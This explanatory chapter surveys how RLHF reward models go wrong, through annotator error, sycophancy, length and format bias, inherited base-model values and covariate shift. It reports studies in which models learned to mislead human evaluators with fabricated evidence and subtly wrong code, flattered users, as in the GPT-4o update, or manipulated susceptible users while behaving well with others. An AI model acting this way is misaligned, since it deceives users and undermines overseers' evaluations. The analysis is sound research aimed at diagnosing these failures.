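Consistent errors get into real data, sometimes without anyone being careless. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Asking annotators to explain their choices may not catch such errors. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot replies and then justify their choices, but sometimes showed them the reply they had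 rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised the rejected reply for its accuracy.

### Labellers who preferred copied sentences

Annotators give some wrong labels in good faith. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case at OpenAI, from the year before the Reddit project. The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers at Scale AI chose the best of four summaries at a time, and the researchers kept retraining the reward model on new choices as GPT-2 changed.

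After 60,000 labels, the generator had become a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They liked an even cruder method slightly better, which was to copy the first three sentences of the source.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for why their generator "degenerated to copying". Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying. On this account, the labellers did as they were told. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying model's summaries were accurate for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained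 by imitation.

That does not explain why labellers preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The second explanation is that copying is quick to check, so a labeller who looks mainly for copied sentences can approve a summary without much reading. The researchers concluded that what the labellers evaluated did not match the quality they had wanted the model to learn. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% with each other and the 25% expected from guessing.

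Part of the labellers' surprising preference in 2019 may have been a fair judgment of poor reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues, who continued the work a year later, described the earlier summaries as fairly low in quality by the researchers' own standards. But their new labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary, and this time the researchers checked the ratings by hand and generally agreed. When annotators and researchers disagree, someone has applied the wrong standard, but finding out who takes further work.

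Ziegler and colleagues recognised that their evaluation could not settle this, because the labellers who judged the final summaries came from the same firm as those whose labels trained the reward model. High ratings from these labellers show that the generator has learned to satisfy them, whether or not their standard is correct.

### Annotators and agreeable answers

Chatbots brought a similar problem called sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user when it should correct them. To find out whether human annotations encourage this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the annotator's choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive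 features, although truthfulness also raised a reply's chances of being chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

A second experiment set agreement more directly against truth. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

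The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored the agreeable reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. That figure overstates the problem, because the comparison sets a correction with no explanation against the best of thousands of attempts at persuasion. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable falsehood higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also generally preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, and they could not look anything up, so they probably chose the false answer because it convinced them rather than because it flattered them.

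Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect on the generator. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the exponential tilting formula to this case. If a share s of the reference model's replies agree with a false belief, the optimal generator's share differs from s by

s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting replies, and Z is the average over all replies. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.2 points more than every correction, which is what a preference of 55 to 45 would produce. With β at 0.1 the optimal generator agrees 65% of the time. The factor s(1 − s) means that a model which practically never agrees with a falsehood is hardly affected.

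Optimisation can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on whether the reward for agreeing with the user outweighs the reward for truthfulness. This may be why optimisation had mixed effects in the experiments of Sharma and colleagues. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback to suit the user and repeated users' mistakes. But using the same reward model to select the best of n replies from another model made some kinds of sycophancy rarer. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began.

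Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later put less of the blame on annotators. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They graded replies in three datasets of human choices and found that people chose the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare two chatbots, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. The preference was often strongest when the user's claim was sound.

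Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three openly documented models. After imitation training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. This is good evidence that annotators' choices are not the main source of sycophancy in those models. The evidence is weaker for reward models, because preference training in all three adjusted the generator directly on pairs of replies, without reinforcement learning against a learned reward.

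Like flattery, an assertive tone can distort annotators' judgements. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators preferred more assertive text, and that assertiveness also affected whether they judged the text to contain errors. Asking annotators specifically about errors may therefore not stop them from rewarding confidence. The annotators in the study also gave too little weight to factual mistakes in their overall preference scores.

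### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

If annotators accept persuasive falsehoods, a generator might learn to write them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

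For the questions, they trained one generator against a reward model fitted to general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena, and another against one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. Their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This crude reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other.

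They sampled 250 questions for each task and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. For question answering, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. For programming, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

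| Task and source of the reward | Rise in outputs judged correct | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

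The models' correctness barely changed. Evaluators approved more outputs because they accepted more wrong ones, and in one setting their judgments became less accurate than random guessing. On programs, they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests after the models' training than before, so they had not become lazier.

The outputs suggest how this happened. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and its invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible, including made-up statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Its wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3%,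 but it failed the first test an evaluator tried.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the likely cause is the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The study covers only two tasks and models of about 7 billion parameters. Its evaluators also worked under strict time limits, and they would surely make fewer mistakes with an hour for each question. But short time limits are common in annotation work, and the judgements behind the second reward model came from people who had no time limit.

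This failure is harder to notice than the one in the Sudoku experiment, where anyone who looked at the grids could see that the reward was wrong. Here the proxy reward and the ratings of new human evaluators rose together, so a developer who ran an ordinary human evaluation would have concluded that the model had improved.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The largest public case involved the judgements of users instead of paid annotators. Williams and Carroll (2024) had warned of the risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which describes an experiment with simulated users who gave a thumbs-up to replies they liked. Models reliably learned to manipulate susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

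On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the post, the new signal and other changes together weakened the main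 reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including the use of thumbs-up data, the handling of memory, and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed.

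Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. But the trial measured, among other things, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of judgement that the update had begun to reward, so it shared the fault it needed to detect, as did the Sudoku test set with its mislabelled grids. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the numbers were favourable.

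### Whether the reward model is in error

In several of these cases the reward model correctly predicted annotators' preferences, as it was trained to do. If annotators prefer a persuasive falsehood and the reward model scores it highly, the score matches their preference but is wrong as a measure of true reward. Shapira and colleagues accordingly describe a systematic tilt in a learned reward as a statistical footprint of the feedback.

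Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: what developers really want, what human evaluators approve under ordinary conditions, and what the reward model predicts. The reward model's predictions can differ from the evaluators' judgments, which can in turn differ from what developers want. More annotations of the same kind, or a larger network, can reduce only the first difference. Held-out accuracy also measures only the first, since it is calculated by treating the annotators' choices as correct. A reward model that predicts those choices more accurately may even be further from what developers want, because it will reproduce a subtle bias that a cruder model would miss.

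Developers therefore need to know whether their label errors come from carelessness or persuasion before they pay for new labels. Suppose five annotators label each pair and the majority decides. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But on pairs where a persuasive falsehood leaves each annotator only 40% likely to be right, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting makes the labels worse. Relabeling the pairs has the same limit if the same people answer the same question under the same conditions.

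In that case, it helps to change the conditions under which annotators judge text. After the copying episode, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches instead of continuously, which made quality easier to control. They also gave annotators detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. A rule against copying would have taken less work, but it would have fixed only the fault they already knew about. When annotators cannot check a claim in the time they have, clearer instructions are unlikely to be enough, and the annotators may need more time, access to sources or relevant expertise.

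A comparison of datasets by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that the choice of annotators and instructions might matter a lot. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for whichever reply they like. It had a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The two datasets also contain different conversations and replies, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the annotators and their instructions.

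## Features that happen to accompany good ratings

A reward model can learn to reward the wrong features even when every annotation is correct. Suppose half the answers on a question-and-answer site come from careful writers and half from hasty ones. Careful writers give a good answer 90% of the time and a long one 80% of the time. Hasty writers give a good answer 30% of the time and a long one 20% of the time. Within each group, length is unrelated to quality. Then 78% of the long answers are good, compared with 42% of the short ones. Length predicts quality because careful writers tend to write answers that are both long and good, but padding an answer would not make it better.

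A model that only has to predict ratings should use length here, because length improves its accuracy on new answers from the same site. But a generator trained on the model's score can raise that score by writing longer answers that are no more careful.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines spurious features using a list of measurable features of a text, such as its length, politeness and confidence. A feature is spurious if changing it doesn't change the expected true reward when the prompt and all the other listed features are held fixed. In the example, length is spurious if the list also includes the writer's care. If nobody has measured care, length counts as relevant because it correlates with quality in that collection of texts. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on both the list and the collection. The paper adds that many different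 reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, so preference data alone may not separate a spurious feature from a relevant one.

### Why a network settles for the simple feature

A network can compute a text's length more easily than its correctness, and once length predicts the ratings well, the training loss does little to make it learn correctness too. For each pair of texts, the loss pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred text's score minus the other's. The strength is 0.5 when the gap is zero, but only 0.0067 if length has already opened a gap of 5. The loss still pushes hard on pairs where length fails to predict the preference, but there may be very few of them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which networks trained by gradient descent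 learned simpler functions first.

To show this, Pang and colleagues built a second version of their Sudoku task with no wrong labels. They trained their classifier on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 randomly sampled invalid ones. The last nine numbers form the bottom row, so they never repeat in a valid grid, but 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeat there. This is the rate expected by chance, because nine random digits from 1 to 9 are all different only 0.09% of the time (9!/9⁹).

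A rule that accepts any grid whose bottom row has no repeats would be right on every valid grid and on 99.9% of the invalid ones, or about 99.95% of the whole collection. The classifier scored 99.9% on its test set, so it could have done that well by checking only the bottom row. Only about 200 of the 200,000 invalid grids had no repeats in that row, and the classifier could have learned only from those that it needed to check more.

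In the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning, the generator wrote 133,283 continuations with no repeats in the last nine numbers, and 92.8% of them were wrong. The wrong ones earned an average reward of 0.983, compared with 0.999 for the right ones, so the generator had almost nothing to gain by getting the rest of the grid right.

The bottom row is probably not the whole explanation. The 13,053 continuations with a repeat in that row still earned 0.670 on average, and a classifier that checked only that row would have scored them near zero. Every grid the generator completed began with at least 36 cells from a valid grid, whereas a random invalid grid has repeats nearly everywhere. The generator's mistakes therefore looked much more like valid grids than almost anything the classifier had learned to reject. In the first Sudoku experiment, 300,000 of the invalid grids were valid ones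 with two cells swapped, and such near misses force a classifier to check more of the grid. The second collection was misleading because of which grids the researchers chose to label.

### Ellipses in Chinese–English translation

Pang and colleagues found a similar effect in real annotations, which were experts' error marks on Chinese-to-English translations of sentences from news and TED talks. The classifier, which began as a translation model, read the whole translation and gave each token a reward equal to its estimated probability of being error-free. The researchers then used these rewards to train a translation model of about 83 million parameters, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1.

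The experts had left 98.3% of ellipses ("...") unmarked. During training, the reward for an ellipsis stayed close to 1, and the share of translations containing one rose to more than three quarters, while the total reward also rose. BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one, was 23.1 for the imitation-trained model and did not exceed 21.0 in any run with the learned reward. BLEU is a rough measure that can fall when a translation is merely reworded, but ellipses are unwanted in most news translations.

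In another run, the word "conduct" spread instead. It made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the annotated data, and experts had marked about 95% of its occurrences as free of error. Where the human translation had 66 countries reporting evidence of Zika transmission by mosquitoes, the model wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". It also described parents who had made a fuss on Facebook as able to "conduct attention". In a further run, the phrase "in accordance with" spread. Pang and colleagues suspect that suppressing such words one at a time would lead the generator to use others that are harder to spot. A later section covers a similar case in ChatGPT, where creature words spread.

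Experts marked at most five errors in each translation, so they left most words of any decent translation unmarked. That makes the 98.3% for ellipses less striking, and judging it requires the unmarked share for all words, which Pang and colleagues do not report. If experts marked 10% of all words, they marked ellipses about a sixth as often as the average word. If they marked 5%, they marked "conduct" about as often as the average word, and its spread needs another explanation.

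The generator may have learned to insert unnecessary tokens because its reward was the sum over all its tokens, so any extra token that looked safe added nearly a full point. Suppose the reference model would insert an ellipsis at some position one time in a thousand. Inserting it every time adds a KL penalty of 0.1 × log 1,000, or 0.69 points, but raises the reward by about 0.98. This is a net gain even if the ellipsis is no safer than other words, provided the rest of the translation keeps its reward. It would also explain why different runs settled on different words, since many tokens are safe enough to produce a net gain.

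The experts mostly saw ellipses where a translator or translation system had some reason to write one. Their approval of those ellipses is weak evidence of how they would rate one inserted for no reason in the middle of a news report, and the data probably contained few ellipses of that kind. The experiment clearly shows that training can spread a harmless-looking token until it spoils the text, but it is less clear how much of the spread came from a correlation between that token and good ratings.

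### Length as the best-studied case

Annotators comparing two answers often prefer the longer one, and generators trained on their choices tend to write longer answers. Stiennon and colleagues anticipated this in the Reddit project and kept only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. Their generators still learned to write longer summaries within that limit.

To estimate how much of the improvement was due to length, they fitted a model of the labellers' choices with two ingredients, the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths:

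log-odds(A preferred to B) = a_A − a_B + c log(length of A / length of B).

Here a_A and a_B measure how much labellers like each source after controlling for length, and c measures the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero gives the predicted choice between two summaries of equal length. For the larger generator, length explained about a third of the gap between reinforcement learning and imitation. Controlling for length lowered labellers' preference for its summaries over the human-written ones by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%.

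The share was much larger in some later experiments. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter generators on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to questions. Stack infers preferences from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of technical question sites. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies and was told to make one of them worse. The researchers sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. Any gain within the bins cannot come from a shift towards longer answers.

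| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the rise in reward came from longer answers. That estimate is shaky because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bins. When the researchers tripled the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the gain remained after accounting for length. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, probably because its answers were already close to the maximum length when training began.

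The training data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models relied heavily on length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. The gap stayed near zero for most pairs, which means the model had learned little from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the model ranked confidently and correctly, and the shorter one in pairs it ranked confidently but wrongly. The model seems to have learned to favour length from a small set of easy pairs and then applied that rule everywhere.

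Balancing the training data by length did not always stop reward models from favoring longer answers. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length was still 0.62. On WebGPT it disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the model had apparently learned little besides length. The most encouraging result was on Stack, where accuracy was 61.9% and there was almost no correlation. More recently, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reported a correlation of 0.53 in a standard reward model whose training data contained no explicit preference for length.

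In their most provocative experiment, Singhal and colleagues threw the reward model away and rewarded only length:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|,

where L is a target such as 156 tokens. They asked a panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, to compare the results with the generator before reinforcement learning. The generators trained on length won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three collections, and those trained on the learned reward won 58%, 58% and 63%.

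A preference for length among the simulated annotators could explain only part of these results. Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the untrained generator and kept the longest. These answers were longer than those of the generators trained on length, but won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Removing the KL penalty also lowered the win rates on those two collections, to 53% and 51%. The researchers suggest that the penalty prevented repetitive filler, so the generator had to add content to reach the target length. If so, rewarding length produced some real improvement, which makes it harder to call length spurious.

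### When length is a real merit

Labellers rated the Reddit generators' longer summaries higher on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage. For summaries of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues estimated how ratings on a seven-point scale changed with length. For the larger generator, whose summaries averaged 175 characters, each extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher. For the human-written references, which averaged 314 characters, the increase was 0.14 points. Extra length seems to have helped very short summaries much more than fairly long ones, although the pattern was uneven across the other models.

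The length-controlled comparison cannot separate these two kinds of length, because it removes the whole effect of length on labellers' ratings, including any part the longer summaries deserved. A third of the gap is therefore an estimate of how much length mattered overall, and the share that counts as reward gaming is probably smaller.

The larger Reddit reward model favoured length more than people did. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, a separate group of people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model nearly matched people on improving edits in general.

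A generator can also improve as much without writing longer answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, against a reward model in the ordinary way, and its average answer on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a method that rescaled rewards to discourage needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This gain was at least comparable to that from ordinary training, so most of the extra tokens were unnecessary.

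Reward models also differ widely in how much they depend on length, even when their overall accuracy is similar. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) split a standard test by whether the better answer was the longer one. FsfairX was right 95% of the time when the better answer was longer and 78% when it was shorter. For GRM, a smaller model, both figures were between 89% and 90%. Their overall scores were 86.7% and 89.0%, which would give a developer little warning of how much more FsfairX depends on length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some newer reward models, trained to ignore length, overcorrect and penalise it.

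### Bold text, lists and the choice of annotators

Formatting gives cleaner evidence than length, because a researcher can remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took 200 chatbot replies for each kind of formatting, paired each reply with a copy that had that formatting removed, and asked several judges to choose between the two. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted version, with ties counted as half.

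| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the standard for an unbiased judge. This is a little strict, since bold text and lists can make an answer easier to use, but it's hard to believe that bold text improves 98 replies in 100.

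These percentages don't show how large the gap in score is. In an example from Shinoda and colleagues, FsfairX scored two explanations of why leaves change colour. One was long, had phrases in bold and invented an "autumn hormone". The other was short and correct. The false answer scored 0.016 points higher, a predicted preference of 50.4 to 49.6. At β = 0.1, this gap would raise the odds of the false answer over the true one by only about 17%. The more serious fault is that being correct did not raise the correct answer's score.

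Preferences for style vary with the annotator. Pang and colleagues warned, without giving data, that annotators from one group might favour their own variety of a language where it has no bearing on quality. Zhang and colleagues compared collections labelled by people with collections labelled by GPT-4. Both tended to prefer longer replies, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also preferred emojis and links, which people did not. A developer who replaces human annotators with a language model may therefore introduce preferences that the human annotators did not have.

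The preference for longer replies also seems to depend on what the annotator is asked. In a collection where GPT-4 gave a general preference, the preferred replies were 36% longer than the others. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 first scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, they were only 13% longer. The two collections also contain different replies, so this comparison is weak evidence at best.

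A reward model can learn to prefer formatted text from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues removed every reply containing lists or bold text from a version of UltraFeedback, trained a reward model on the rest, and then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. Adding about a hundred list pairs, or 0.14% of the training data, raised the win rate for lists from 51% to 71.5%. Adding 0.7% for bold text raised its win rate from 57.5% to 88%. When they used these reward models to train generators, the generators produced more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger with methods that kept scoring the generator's newest replies, such as PPO, than with a method that learned from a fixed batch.

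Even the reward model trained without any formatted examples preferred bold text in 57.5% of 200 pairs. This is only just distinguishable from chance, but training a generator on the model's scores also increased bold text and lists. If the preference is real, it may have come from the language model that the reward model was initialized from.

### What the base model brings

Christian and colleagues tested whether reward models inherit preferences in this way. They studied ten leading open reward models, built on either Llama, a family of language models from Meta, or Gemma, a family from Google. Their method, exhaustive token search, scores every token in the reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a question, so it is certain to find the best one-token answer without sampling. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based reward model scored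 variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

To measure the difference more broadly, the researchers used a psychological dictionary that sorts words into agency (success, freedom, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship). They asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. But even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their top ten answers, averaging 3.7 to 2.3. Gemma-based models averaged 5 to 0.

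The language models on which the reward models were built showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words. This was true of both the instruction-tuned versions and those that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

The ten reward models differed in other ways too, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, used identical data and settings for both, and repeated the token search after every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, more data made the final gap smaller, but closing most of it took about 100,000 pairs or more,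 while the whole Reddit project collected fewer than 65,000.

A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based model even after training on about 100,000 pairs. Published Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also still differed strikingly. However, their developers had used a technique that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, and this may have preserved its preferences as well.

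Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, so favoring one over the other is not an error like rewarding an ellipsis in the middle of a sentence. The evidence also comes mostly from one-word answers, although earlier work found similar patterns in longer ones. But the annotators did not choose between these values. Preference data probably include few comparisons relevant to such a question, and where there are none, the score depends on what the base model had already learned.

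The KL penalty cannot correct this kind of preference if the generator comes from the same family as the reward model. Suppose the reference model is twice as likely to produce "love" as "freedom", and the reward model scores "love" 0.2 points higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal generator is about fifteen times as likely to produce "love", because the formula multiplies the reference model's preference by the reward model's. Christian and colleagues did not train generators on these scores, so the effect of inherited values on longer text has yet to be measured.

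## Text the reward model was never trained to judge

Suppose annotators have rated only translations of 5 to 60 words. Their ratings contain no information about a 300-word translation, but the reward model will still score one. That score depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned from shorter translations.

Under covariate shift, the annotations neither support nor contradict the high score, whereas a spurious correlation has some support in them. Two reward models that fit the same annotations equally well can give the same unfamiliar text opposite scores, and the difference may come only from the random seeds used in training.

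### Why training produces unfamiliar text

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) splits the shift from annotated text to the text scored during reinforcement learning into two parts. The first arises when developers collect annotations on one set of inputs and train the generator on another, so some text is unfamiliar from the start. The second arises as the generator changes. If the reference model wrote the annotated texts, this part is zero before training and tends to grow as updates move the generator towards high-scoring text while the annotations stay fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls the resulting difference in the reward model's accuracy on the two kinds of text the "reward-model generalization gap".

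More annotations of the same kind may not close this gap. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the argument. Write L₁(θ) for the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of texts from the reference model, and Lₜ(θ) for its average loss on pairs from the generator after t updates. Fitting the reward model to unlimited annotations finds the θ₁ that makes L₁ as small as possible. Training at step t needs the θₜ that makes Lₜ as small as possible, and by definition

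Lₜ(θ₁) ≥ Lₜ(θₜ).

The two sides are sure to be equal only while the generator still matches the reference model.

Suppose the quality of a summary L words long is L(120 − L)/3,600, which rises from 0.56 at 20 words to a peak of 1 at 60 words, then falls back to 0.56 at 100. Annotators rate only summaries of 20 to 40 words, and the reward model can fit only a straight line. The best line is accurate within that range, but it gives a 100-word summary a score of about 1.9 instead of 0.56. Even a million more ratings of summaries between 20 and 40 words would not change the line.

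Like the example, the argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly. A perfectly flexible network with unlimited annotations would eventually judge every text correctly, since a language model gives every possible text some probability. But real collections are finite. The Reddit project's 64,832 comparisons would almost certainly have contained no example of a kind of text that the reference model writes once in a billion attempts, and a flexible network can extend beyond its data in even more ways than a straight line can.

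Ackermann and colleagues observed the effect in a toy problem, where each action was a point in a square and the reward model was a network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked the initial policy's actions accurately. As the policy changed, the reward model's accuracy quickly fell, and the true reward rose at first and then declined.

### Sudoku grids that all end in 1

For their third Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues trained the classifier on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, all correctly labeled and all ending in 1. They made the invalid grids by swapping cells in valid ones 1 to 20 times, so the classifier had to learn to detect fairly subtle errors.

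The classifier used as the reward model was right on 96.5% of its test set. It accepted as valid only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 2 to 9. During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the generated grids were valid.

The rules of Sudoku treat all nine numbers alike, so swapping every 1 in a grid with every 7 keeps a valid grid valid and an invalid one invalid. A classifier that had learned the rules would therefore have done equally well on grids ending in 7. This one had learned something that worked only for grids ending in 1, and the test set could not reveal this because every grid in it ended in 1. By the same symmetry, eight in nine valid grids end in another number, so the test set left out most valid grids.

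In the first Sudoku experiment, the classifier learned its error from wrong labels. Here it had no labels for grids ending in 2 to 9, and it might as easily have rejected them all, leaving the generator nothing to exploit. Pang and colleagues do not report how many of the generator's grids ended in 2 to 9, so the evidence that it exploited this gap is indirect. That is still the most likely explanation, because the classifier was nearly perfect on invalid grids ending in 1.

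### A summariser that stopped summarising

The two-word summaries mentioned earlier came from AgreeSum, a task in which a model reads several articles and writes a summary that is faithful to each of them. Pang and colleagues fitted a classifier with 355 million parameters to human judgements of whether a summary was faithful to an article. The classifier was right 79% of the time on held-out data, and they used its estimate as the reward. No summary in the annotated data was shorter than seven tokens. After training, more than 90% of the generator's summaries were at most two tokens long.

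Writing less is an effective way to stay faithful to several articles at once. If a typical claim has an independent 90% chance of being faithful to each of four articles, it has a 66% chance of being faithful to all four. Three such claims have only a 28% chance of all being faithful to all four articles.

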